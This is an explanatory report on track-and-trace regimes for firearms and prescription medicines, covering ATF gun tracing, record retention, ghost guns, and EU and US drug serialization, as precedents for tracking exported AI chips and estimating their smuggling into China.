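# Track-and-trace regimes for other controlled goods as precedents for AI chips

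## What tracking regimes consist of, and why AI chips are candidates

A track-and-trace regime is a set of rules and records that lets a government find out where a controlled item is and who has held it. Tracking follows an item forward from maker to user. Tracing starts with a recovered item, such as a gun found at a crime scene, and works back to its earlier holders. Governments run such regimes for guns, medicines, cigarettes, nuclear material and other goods. Researchers and lawmakers now propose one for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. These chips usually reach their users inside data-center servers.

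The proposals grew out of export controls, the laws that require government permission to send listed goods to certain countries or users. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers evade the restriction through diversion, in which a buyer in a third country acquires the chips in a sale that is, or appears to be, lawful, and someone then sends them to China.

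The largest known case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around chips designed by Nvidia. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, summarizes the charges. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company that was the buyer of record. They say the company had no room to store or use so many machines, and that brokers working with the accused sent most of them to China. The prosecutors explicitly claim that servers arrived there for only part of the total, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. A much smaller case rests on a plea deal. A firm called Hao Global diverted 1,776 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which probably reached China.

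When Supermicro sold the servers, it knew which ones it was shipping and to whom, but some weeks later no official could have said where they were. A tracking regime is meant to let officials know where goods are after they are sold.

### The parts of a regime

Any track-and-trace regime needs a mark on each item, a record of transfers, a way to check that record against the actual items, a duty to report losses, and penalties for breaking the rules.

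AI chips already have the mark. Manufacturers give each chip a unique number that is relatively hard to remove, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Numbering every unit, not just every model or batch, is called serialization. A good mark also has to be hard to copy. The servers around the chips have serial numbers too, and an inspector may look only at those. In 2025 testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cited reporting that smugglers had copied server serial numbers to get through inspections.

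The record lists which numbered items exist and who holds each one. It is called a registry if a single body keeps it. An item's chain of custody is the unbroken list of its holders, from the maker to the present one. For AI chips, the nearest equivalents are sellers' files, export licenses and customs declarations, each of which covers only a step or two between the maker and the present holder.

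A complete record can still be false, so someone has to check it against other evidence, for example by counting the goods. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment holding about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

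Another way is to compare two sets of records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. A mismatch between national totals gives investigators a sense of scale but doesn't identify individual servers.

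Without a duty to report losses, the registry fills up with items that have burned, broken or vanished, and a genuine loss looks the same as a diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, now relies partly on voluntary reporting. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists BIS's sources of leads: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary self-disclosures, and end-use checks, which are official inquiries or visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine and uses the goods as declared.

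The penalty has to reach the person who breaks the rule. American prosecutors can charge a Supermicro employee but can do little about a dealer in Shenzhen, because selling export-controlled chips is not a crime inside China. In a study of chip registration from before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis proposed instead that foreign firms that fail to report transfers lose access to American supply chains, including future chips. That threat works on a company that wants to keep buying, but not on a shell company set up for one shipment.

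### Cost and evasion

Two criteria make it possible to compare regimes for very different goods. The first is cost, including who pays, how much per unit, and how much in total.

Tracking costs for AI chips look small. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software check on chips' locations would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 dedicated servers at roughly $25,000 each annually. Much of the difference may depend on whether the operator needs new servers or can rent existing ones, as a demonstration on H100 chips did. Spread over an illustrative one million exported chips, even the top of that range is $12.50 per chip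 per year. That is little for a chip of the H100's class, which cost between $10,000 and $40,000 in 2023, though it would be far too much to add to a pack of cigarettes.

Taxpayers bear another part of the cost. Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tracking can also cause harm that no one is billed for, such as delaying a legitimate customer over a false alarm or leading foreign buyers to distrust American chips and look elsewhere.

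The second yardstick is the evasion rate, which is the share of controlled goods that escapes the regime. Almost nobody observes this rate, and the share of checks that fail, which agencies do observe, can be very different from it.

Suppose a country exports 10,000 chips in a year and smugglers divert 500 of them. The export agency can carry out at most 200 checks. It knows some warning signs, such as a buyer founded last month or an address with no data center, and 1,000 of the chips went to buyers with such signs.

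| Buyers | Chips exported | Chips diverted | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With warning signs | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| All others | 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The same amount of smuggling can produce very different failure rates, depending on which buyers the agency checks. If it uses all 200 checks on suspicious buyers, about 60 will fail, and a newspaper may report that 30 percent of exported chips go missing. If it picks 200 chips at random from the whole 10,000, about 10 will fail. If it checks only trusted buyers, four or five will fail. An agency that checks both groups can recover the true rate by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of exports (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2% = 5%), but it must then use scarce checks on buyers nobody suspects.

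The 60 failed checks identified only 12 percent of the 500 diverted chips. This detection rate also differs from the failure rate. These figures assume that the checks are accurate. If copied serial numbers let half of the diverted chips pass inspection, the failure rate halves but the evasion rate stays the same.

Checks on AI chips are targeted in this way. US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Nvidia sent its own staff to inspect the installation of one $120 million order because the order was so large. Targeting is sensible because it catches more smugglers per visit, but it makes the results useless as a direct measure of evasion.

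The number of diverted chips a method finds per dollar combines the two measures. CSET's researchers compared methods this way in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never did better than timing how long signals take to travel between a chip and trusted servers.

### From designer to data center

Nvidia and its competitor AMD design most AI chips. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then produces them. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds the chips into machines, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data center.

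Few firms handle the early stages of this path. Convergence Analysis put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of high-end AI chip sales at over 95 percent. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC did over 90 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This concentration creates a choke point, where a government that controls a few firms controls nearly all the goods. Numbering every chip and entering it in a registry when it is made would take the cooperation of a handful of companies, all of which already keep good records.

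Smuggling becomes harder to prevent after chips leave the server maker, because the supply chain branches out. Feldgoise explains that each additional transaction gives smugglers an opportunity, and that American police are poorly placed to detect smuggling because most of the chips are made abroad and may never enter the United States. Convergence Analysis found a legal gap at the same stage. American law has precedents for requiring American organizations to report transfers of arms and military technology, but none for requiring one foreign company to report a sale to another.

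People can also use AI chips without possessing them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without any chip crossing a border, and US rules generally permitted this as of April 2026. Tracking the chips' location would not reveal this use.

### How many chips reach China

In October 2026 CSET cited an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The source is most likely Epoch AI's study, which has a central estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI estimates that these chips have the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 looks closer to the one CSET cited, but it also measures computing power in H100s, and ChinaTalk's count of actual chips was 378,000.

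Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, from diversion and from resale. For diversion, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000, reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases. For resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents from diversion and 700,000 from resale.

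The rough agreement between the two sides is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because both rely on a few of the same cases. The resale side draws heavily on CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, but described the stock figures in them as patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS estimate, so the three published totals are not independent. On the diversion side, Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged computing power, so the evidence would look very different if the allegations in either case proved unfounded.

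The biggest unknown is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discounts, 157,000 known chips would imply a total of about 196,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of the trade, and 1.57 million if they detect 10 percent.

Nobody now seriously disputes that AI chips are being smuggled into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into the country. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be an acceptable evasion rate for many goods, but they provide about a third of China's.

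### From registry proposals to the Chip Security Act

Early in the debate, people who wanted to govern AI through its hardware asked on internet forums which existing systems recorded who owns what. Their lists included firearms, fissile material, cars, real estate and some financial instruments, and one reply added chemical weapons and their precursors. The Asterisk essay of 2023 proposed a registry that would list each chip's owner, be updated with every sale, and note damaged and retired chips. It named nuclear material, shares and cars as precedents and judged the tracking of physical objects "not a difficult technical problem", given coordination and incentives. It did not discuss what those precedents cost or how much they fail to track.

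Senator Tom Cotton introduced the idea in Congress as the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As of December 4, 2026, the act is close to passage but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and congressional leaders have since agreed to include it and two other chip bills in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the text of the defense bill may appear within days.

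The committee's version of the bill, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, contains most of the parts of a tracking regime. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Either periodic audits at the buyer's site or timed location signals would qualify. The department would also have to write a rule requiring that BIS be told whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or shows signs of tampering. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The early proposals began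 with a registry, which is optional in this version. The department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

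## Tracing guns through serial numbers and dealers' records

The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) handles more than 600,000 requests to trace a gun each year without a central registry. Its National Tracing Center starts from the gun's serial number and follows the gun through the records of each company that handled it. Federal law forbids ATF to merge those records into a single list of owners. The system dates from the Gun Control Act of 1968, so there are decades of results to learn from.

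### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

A trace begins when police recover a gun during a criminal investigation and want to know how its possessor got it. They send its markings to the center, which identifies the manufacturer, or the importer if the gun is foreign. ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the center describes how the search then moves down the distribution chain. The manufacturer's records show which wholesaler received the gun, the wholesaler's records show which retail dealer received it, and the dealer's records show who first bought it at retail.

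Every licensed business must log each gun it acquires or passes on. When a dealer sells to a member of the public, the buyer also completes Form 4473, which asks for a name, an address and other personal details. The dealer keeps the form on the premises. While the dealer stays in business, ATF normally sees it only if an inspector visits or a trace leads to that dealer.

Many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers have joined NTC Connect, a free program that lets the center search their electronic sales records directly, but only by serial number. The data stay with the company. Nvidia or a server maker could let officials search its records the same way without handing over a customer list.

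ATF often completes urgent traces in less than 24 hours and routine ones in seven to ten days, according to its director's testimony (Cekada 2026). After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced a gun he had left at the scene. In a leaflet defending the tracing center, ATF (2026) recounts that the trace produced the name of Robert Crimo III, whom nobody had yet suspected. Police arrested him within hours.

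Crimo had bought the gun himself, which made his case easy. In nearly 56 percent of the trace requests from 2022 and 2023, the purchaser was not the person found with the gun, according to a Justice Department summary of ATF's study of gun trafficking. The trail normally ends at the first retail sale because only licensed businesses have to keep records. If the first buyer later sells the gun privately, gives it away or has it stolen, no dealer's file records the change, so detectives have to find that buyer and ask what happened to it.

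Theft widens this gap. Licensed businesses must report a lost or stolen gun to ATF within 48 hours, but 95 percent of the nearly 1.1 million guns reported stolen between 2019 and 2023 were taken from private citizens. ATF used to narrow the gap slightly by making some dealers report the secondhand guns they sold. It chose dealers whose guns often turned up in crimes soon after sale. The program helped complete about 2.5 percent of traces, but ATF suspended it in May 2025, according to *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) by Everytown, an advocacy group that supports stricter gun laws.

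A chip registry that recorded only the first sale would have the same gap. In the Supermicro case, it would have listed the pass-through company that bought the servers but no one who received them afterward.

### The ban on a central registry

Congress has prohibited a gun registry several times. From fiscal year 1979, ATF's annual budget laws barred it from spending money to consolidate or centralize dealers' records, and Congress made that restriction permanent in fiscal 2012. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 separately prohibits a registry of firearms, their owners or their sales. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article on a website run by Everytown, counts four such provisions. The Tiahrt Amendment of 2003 restricts what ATF may do with trace results. The House Oversight Committee's *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections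 and the Second Amendment* describes it as a prohibition on disseminating trace data.

ATF nevertheless holds many sales records. A licensed business that closes without a successor must send its files to the tracing center within 30 days, because guns it sold may turn up in crimes for decades. The center scans the files. *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule, puts the archive at about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, with roughly 6.8 million more records arriving each month. Staff can look up a serial number but cannot search by a person's name, and ATF does not run the character-recognition software that would turn the images into searchable text.

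These files are essential to the system. In 2023 the center used closed dealers' records in 303,752 of 654,064 traces, or 46 percent. One such file led investigators to the purchaser of the rifle used in the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024. A similar rule would be useful for chips, since a shell company set up for one shipment would have to leave its files behind, but it would work only where the rule could be enforced against the company.

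People disagree about whether the archive amounts to a registry. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the system of scanned images complied with the law. It also found that ATF had sometimes breached the spending restriction elsewhere and needed to follow its own policies more closely.

The federal government does keep a registry of machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and a few other types of weapons, which owners must register under the National Firearms Act. ATF processed registrations covering 5.8 million of these weapons in fiscal 2025. But the registry is now weaker, because in October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing registration for silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns (Williams 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements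 for silencers, short-barreled rifles*).

### How often a trace succeeds

The tracing center received 654,879 requests in fiscal 2025, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet* for that year. ATF said in October 2026 that about 75 percent of requests yield a lead. That matches the figures for fiscal 2024, when the center conducted 614,995 traces and identified a purchaser in 464,325 of them. The same calculation gives about 73 percent for fiscal 2025. From 2017 to 2023, police submitted 2,959,257 guns and ATF traced 2,307,686 of them, or 78 percent, to a known purchaser.

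A "lead" here seems to mean only a purchaser's name, not a solved crime. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee on behalf of the lobby group Gun Owners of America, Pratt (2026) quotes an ATF statement that the center has "no ability to determine the successful prosecution" of the cases it assists. Pratt concludes that there is no solid evidence that tracing helps solve crimes. Cases such as Highland Park show that this conclusion goes too far, but ATF cannot say how common such cases are.

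Some traces fail for known reasons. ATF has reported 65,945 recovered guns that it could not trace because they were made before 1968, when serial numbers became compulsory on every gun. Criminals grind the serial numbers off other guns, though ATF's laboratory can sometimes recover them. Missing paperwork used to cause few failures. In fiscal 2021, only 1,349 of 528,058 traces failed because a dealer had destroyed records more than 20 years old.

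The failure rate of about a quarter does not measure evasion, because it covers only guns that police recovered and chose to submit for tracing. As of 2024, about 55 percent of American law enforcement agencies used ATF's online tracing system. A successful trace may still lead to a buyer who passed the gun straight to a trafficker, so diversion can occur even when the records work as intended.

Tracing can still expose diversion after the fact, when investigators examine many traces together. One sign is a short interval between a gun's last known purchase and its recovery by police. The median interval fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.9 years in 2023. Another sign is bulk buying, so dealers must tell ATF when one customer buys two or more handguns within five business days. In 2023 a dealer near Atlanta reported young men paying cash for large numbers of military-style guns. Traces then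 led ATF to other dealers who had sold the same models and to more straw purchasers, people who buy guns on someone else's behalf. The investigation covered about 116 guns and ended with charges against nine people in a ring that supplied Mexican cartels.

Gun tracing depends on police finding guns, which they do every day. They seldom find smuggled AI chips, because the chips end up in data centers in China. Officials who relied on tracing alone would therefore have few serial numbers to start from.

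### What the records cost

The cost of the system is hard to establish. ATF's 2026 proposal on record-keeping includes a cost analysis but does not estimate what dealers spend on records or what it costs to mark guns. ATF notes that electronic systems often require spending on hardware, software and training. It also believes that large dealers already have adequate systems and that a negligible number of businesses paid for new storage or digitization after 2022, when it began requiring them to keep old records. Keeping existing records therefore seems to add little cost.

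Licensed businesses transferred at least 106.8 million guns to the public from 2017 through 2023, or about 15 million a year. At that volume, each additional dollar of paperwork per gun would cost roughly $15 million a year.

Police pay nothing for traces. ATF's budget was about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $2,400 per trace request. The true cost of a trace must be far lower, because most ATF staff do other work, such as criminal investigations.

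Tracing also requires inspections, and ATF does few of them. It carried out 8,472 compliance inspections of gun businesses and collectors in fiscal 2025, when there were 127,739 active licenses. At that rate, it would inspect each licensee about once every 15 years. Inspectors found no violations in 4,604 of those visits. In the others, the most frequent violation was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely log of guns received and sold. Inspectors cited it 40,763 times, and any one of those errors could stop a trace partway along the chain of sales.

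### The proposal to destroy old records

ATF has twice changed how long gun dealers must keep records. Dealers had to keep them permanently until 1985, when ATF began allowing them to destroy sales records after 20 years. It restored the permanent requirement in 2022. In May 2026 it proposed a limit of either 20 or 30 years. The proposal would also apply such a limit, for the first time, to ATF's own archive of files from closed dealers. Manufacturers and importers would still have to keep permanent records of the guns they make or import.

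ATF argues that old records are expensive to keep and less and less useful. Records more than 20 years old accounted for 25 percent of successful traces in 2015 and 11 percent in 2024. Older guns are more likely to have changed hands privately, so knowing the first buyer helps less. ATF also wants to calm fears that it has built a registry or will build one.

The same document sets out what the change would have cost in fiscal 2024, had the older records already been gone.

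| Records kept for | Successful traces that would have failed | Share of successful traces | Traces using closed dealers' files older than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 49,920 | 11% | 48,319 |
| 30 years | 29,377 | 6% | 29,060 |

The last column is ATF's separate count for 2024, and it suggests that nearly all the harm would come from ATF destroying its own archive, and little from letting dealers discard old records. Experience under the earlier 20-year rule supports this. Everytown cites ATF figures from 2022 showing that 16,324 traces failed between 2010 and 2021 because dealers had destroyed records, an average of 1,360 a year. Throughout that period ATF kept everything that closed dealers sent in, so the new proposal goes much further than the old rule.

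The estimate of 49,920 probably overstates the immediate loss, because ATF appears to count a record's age from the date of sale, while the limit on its archive would run from the date it received the file. For example, the record of a 1998 sale that reached ATF in 2015 counts as lost in the estimate, but under a 20-year limit ATF would keep it until 2035.

Everytown argues that ATF's estimate is too low. ATF found that 12.9 percent of traced guns had been sold more than 20 years earlier, and Everytown applies that share to all trace requests to get more than 67,000 a year. But ATF can calculate the time since sale only for guns it has traced to a purchaser. Applying the share to those guns alone gives about 42,500 a year, which is below ATF's estimate.

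Everytown has a better argument about the future. The share of traces that need old records has fallen mainly because police now trace many more guns that were sold recently. The number that need records over 20 years old fell only slightly, from 55,036 in 2015 to 49,920 in 2024, and the number that need records over 30 years old rose from 23,135 to 29,377. The United States made and imported 55.6 million guns in the 1990s and 150.6 million between 2012 and 2021. Sales records for the later group will start to turn 20 years old in 2032.

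ATF weighs these losses against savings for the industry, which it describes as "of unknown magnitude". Only 17 percent of the licensees it examined had held a license for 20 years or more, so most dealers have no records old enough to throw away. To save money, dealers could send their oldest files to ATF instead of destroying them, as Everytown suggests and as ATF encouraged in 2013.

That would not satisfy people who object to the archive itself. Pratt calls it effectively a registry and argues that the records should not be retained at all. He mainly fears confiscation. When ATF tried to restrict pistols with stabilizing braces, he says, it could have used the sales forms to identify their owners. He also cites New York City, which began registering rifles and shotguns in the 1960s and banned some of them in 1991, and he warns that hackers could steal the files. Twenty-nine members of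 Congress urged ATF to limit retention and stop digitizing records, according to Targeted News Service.

Everytown replies that these fears are baseless because the law prohibits a registry and ATF's director has promised not to create one. This does not fully answer Pratt, who worries about what a future government might do. The archive contains names and addresses, and ordinary text-recognition software could make many of them searchable if Congress lifted the ban. The proposal would do little to prevent this. ATF estimates that 500 million of its 1.3 billion images are more than 20 years old, so destroying those would leave about 800 million newer ones, which are the most likely to name a gun's present owner.

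The comment period closed in August 2026, but the argument over the archive continued. In November, a House subcommittee questioned ATF, and James Comer, the committee's chairman, said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that ATF's retention policies must not violate gun owners' rights.

### Guns without serial numbers

Tracing fails completely when a gun has no serial number. Most such guns today are privately made firearms, often called ghost guns, which people assemble from kits or produce with 3D printers. Because no licensed company makes or sells the finished gun, it normally has no serial number or sales record. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, a chapter of its trafficking study, gives the number of suspected ghost guns that police recovered and reported each year.

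| Year | Suspected privately made guns reported to ATF |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
| 2018 | 2,648 |
| 2019 | 5,926 |
| 2020 | 8,504 |
| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 27,232 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

ATF attributes the rise in reports of privately made guns both to more people making them and to police getting better at recognizing and reporting them, but does not say how much each contributed. Greater use of the tracing system explains very little of the increase. Trace requests of all kinds grew by 52 percent between 2017 and 2023. If reports of privately made guns had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 2,500 of them in 2023.

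Greater police awareness is harder to rule out as an explanation for the increase. ATF had to teach officers across roughly 18,000 agencies what to look for, and it believes that many recovered guns still go unreported. California's own count of recoveries provides a partial check because it does not depend on what police report to ATF. According to The Smoking Gun's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule*, recoveries in the state rose by 592 percent from 2019 to 2021, while ATF's national count rose by 225 percent. California officers may also have become better at spotting these guns, but a nearly sevenfold rise in two years is hard to explain without a large increase in the number of guns.

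Later growth elsewhere may be due more to reporting. Outside California, the yearly average rose from 3,421 in 2017–2021 to 16,799 in 2022–2023. Some of the local numbers look odd. North Dakota, with fewer than 800,000 people, reported 998 privately made guns in 2022 and 2023, more than the District of Columbia. Between 2019 and 2023, it also reported 980 conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. ATF includes these devices in its count of privately made guns, so a few large seizures could account for most of the state's total.

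The kits exploited a gap in the definition of a firearm. Under the 1968 law, a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the rest together, counts as a firearm by itself and needs a serial number. Companies such as Polymer80 sold nearly complete frames with the drill bits and templates to finish them within minutes. They argued that an unfinished frame was not a firearm, so it needed no serial number and its buyer needed no background check.

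ATF closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect in August 2022. Kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun now count as firearms. Sellers must put serial numbers on them, keep records and run background checks. The rule also set marking and record-keeping requirements for privately made guns that pass through licensed dealers. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the 1968 law covers "some" kits and unfinished frames, which leaves room for disputes over particular products.

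Recoveries stopped climbing soon after the rule took effect. ATF's national count rose by only 1 percent in 2023, and California's fell by 28 percent between 2021 and 2023. In a survey of American cities, Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns dropped by 43 percent from 2022 to 2024. The rule was not the only cause. At least 17 states passed their own laws, lawsuits helped put Polymer80 out of business, and police were recovering fewer crime guns overall. The drop in Polymer80 recoveries may also partly reflect a shift to other companies' products.

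Some of that shift is visible in 20 large cities, where recoveries of 3D-printed guns increased by nearly 1,000 percent in five years, though probably from a small base. A rule on kits applies to the companies that sell them, so it does not reach someone who prints a frame at home. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip at home, so evading chip controls this way would require a chip factory outside the controlled supply chain. The national count of privately made guns will be difficult to interpret because ATF made it easier for police to report them, including 3D-printed ones, in August 2024. A rise after that date could come from easier reporting as well as from an increase in the guns themselves.

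## Checking every medicine pack against a database

ATF traces a gun after police recover it. Medicine regulators want to find a fake before a patient takes it, so somebody has to check even packs that look normal. The European Union and the United States both require makers to put a unique number on each pack of prescription medicine. European pharmacists are supposed to look up that number in a shared database whenever they dispense a pack. American companies pass the number down the supply chain with the record of each sale, and usually look it up only when a pack seems suspicious.

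### A pack's route through the European system

The EU passed its Falsified Medicines Directive in 2011, and the rules on numbering packs took effect in February 2019. A falsified medicine is one with a false identity, source or history, so a genuine drug sold with forged papers counts too.

The maker seals the box so that tampering will show and prints a square barcode on it. The barcode holds a product code, a serial number, a batch number and an expiry date. The maker then uploads the serial number to a hub run by the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), a non-profit that represents drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies. National databases connect to the hub.

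Wholesalers check packs only where the risk is higher, so a wholesaler that buys a pack directly from the maker does not have to scan it. The EU did not leave all the checking to pharmacies because, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2015), a fake might then circulate for months or years before anyone noticed it.

The pharmacist scans the box and marks its number as used, which is officially called decommissioning. Staff can look up a number several times before that, according to *Falsified Medicines Directive in a Secondary Care Environment*, a study of hospitals. But if anyone tries to decommission the same number again, the system raises an alarm, according to *securPharm* (2026), a fact sheet from ABDA, the German pharmacists' federation.

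The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), its official review of the directive, notes that the database gives no overview of stocks and does not show where packs are, because it was not designed to. With a chip database built the same way, a buyer could check whether a serial number was genuine, but officials could not find out whether the chip had gone to China.

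### A pack's route through the American system

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 creates no central database. When the maker sells a pack to a wholesaler, it sends a record of the sale and a statement. Under the U.S. Code, the seller declares in this statement, among other things, that it is authorized to trade, that it received the same kind of record from the previous owner, and that it did not knowingly give false information. The wholesaler sends a new record to the pharmacy. Companies keep these records for six years and must produce them when a regulator asks, according to *FDA's DSCSA Exemption for Connected Trading Partners* by NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards. An investigator can therefore follow a pack from company to company, much as ATF follows a gun.

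A pharmacist who suspects a pack can ask its maker about the number on it. The maker must then say whether it put that number on a pack, Westergren explains on the legal site JD Supra. The law does not require the pharmacist to check every pack this way, or to mark the number as used when the patient collects the medicine.

The records show who owns a pack, not who physically holds it, according to the pharmacy training company PowerPak. For chips, such records could miss the kind of pass-through sale that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

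### Why small pharmacies come last

Congress gave the industry ten years to build the American system. Makers had to number their packs by November 2017, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, waited another year to enforce this. Repackagers had to stop buying unnumbered packs in 2018, wholesalers in 2019 and pharmacies in 2020. Wholesalers were also supposed to start checking the numbers on returned packs in 2019, but the FDA delayed enforcement to 2020 and then to 2023, according to RAPS's *FDA delays enforcement of some DSCSA provisions*.

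The hardest requirement was to exchange electronic records for each pack, not just for each batch. The law set a deadline of November 27, 2023 for everyone, but FDA first allowed an extra year and then gave each group its own deadline.

| Group | Current deadline for pack-level electronic records | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and repackagers | May 27, 2025 | 18 months |
| Wholesalers | August 27, 2025 | 21 months |
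| Larger pharmacies and other dispensers | November 27, 2025 | 24 months |
| Small pharmacies and other small dispensers | November 27, 2027 | 48 months |

FDA granted the 2024 exemptions to avoid disrupting the medicine supply, as RAPS's *FDA announces broad DSCSA exemptions* reported. A wholesaler that cannot send or read the right data may have to hold back a shipment of good drugs. Most distributors met their 2025 deadline.

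Small pharmacies had until November 2026 to comply, but in August 2026 FDA gave them another year. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small dispenser as one whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The law requires FDA to study whether such businesses can afford the hardware and software, keep them running and fit them into their work. FDA opened its survey for that study only in August 2026. According to *A Refill on Relief*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, FDA must then publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting.

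These businesses have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a new system. According to a document on the FDA website, 67,000 places dispense prescription drugs, and many of them buy from several wholesalers. A pharmacy also cannot receive electronic records until its suppliers can send them.

Those exempted must still follow the older rules, including the requirement to buy numbered packs from authorized sellers. In April 2026, the FDA sent Pure Indulgence Aesthetics a warning letter for failing to show that it had done so. For now, though, the exemption means that the newest records can stop at the wholesaler.

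The smallest participants, such as resellers and small data centers, would probably also be the last to come under a chip regime. Delay would do more harm there, because most diversion happens after the server maker sells the servers.

### Copied numbers, stolen packs and unlicensed sellers

The two designs have different blind spots.

| Problem | European check at the pharmacy | American sales records |
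|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Raises an alarm | Goes unnoticed unless someone asks the maker |
| Number copied from a genuine pack | Raises an alarm if the number is already inactive | The maker may confirm the number as genuine |
| Genuine pack stolen before sale | Passes unless someone has flagged the theft | The seller has to forge a record of purchase |
| Genuine pack resold after a patient received it | Raises an alarm if the first pharmacist checked it out | The seller has to forge a record of purchase |
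| Pack sold by an unlicensed website | No check | No records |

In the best-known European success, scanning exposed fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic, which was in short supply. The pens carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers copied from genuine packs, but when staff scanned them, the database showed that the numbers were inactive. The European Medicines Agency warned of the fakes in October 2023. By the time they were detected, two British wholesalers had already bought some from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, according to *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), a notice from the British regulator, MHRA. Regulators found no evidence that any had reached patients through legal pharmacies.

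The scan caught the fakes because the copied numbers were no longer active. If the fakes had carried active numbers and reached a pharmacy before the genuine packs did, the pharmacist would have seen nothing wrong in the database. The alarm would have come later, when another pharmacist scanned a genuine pack.

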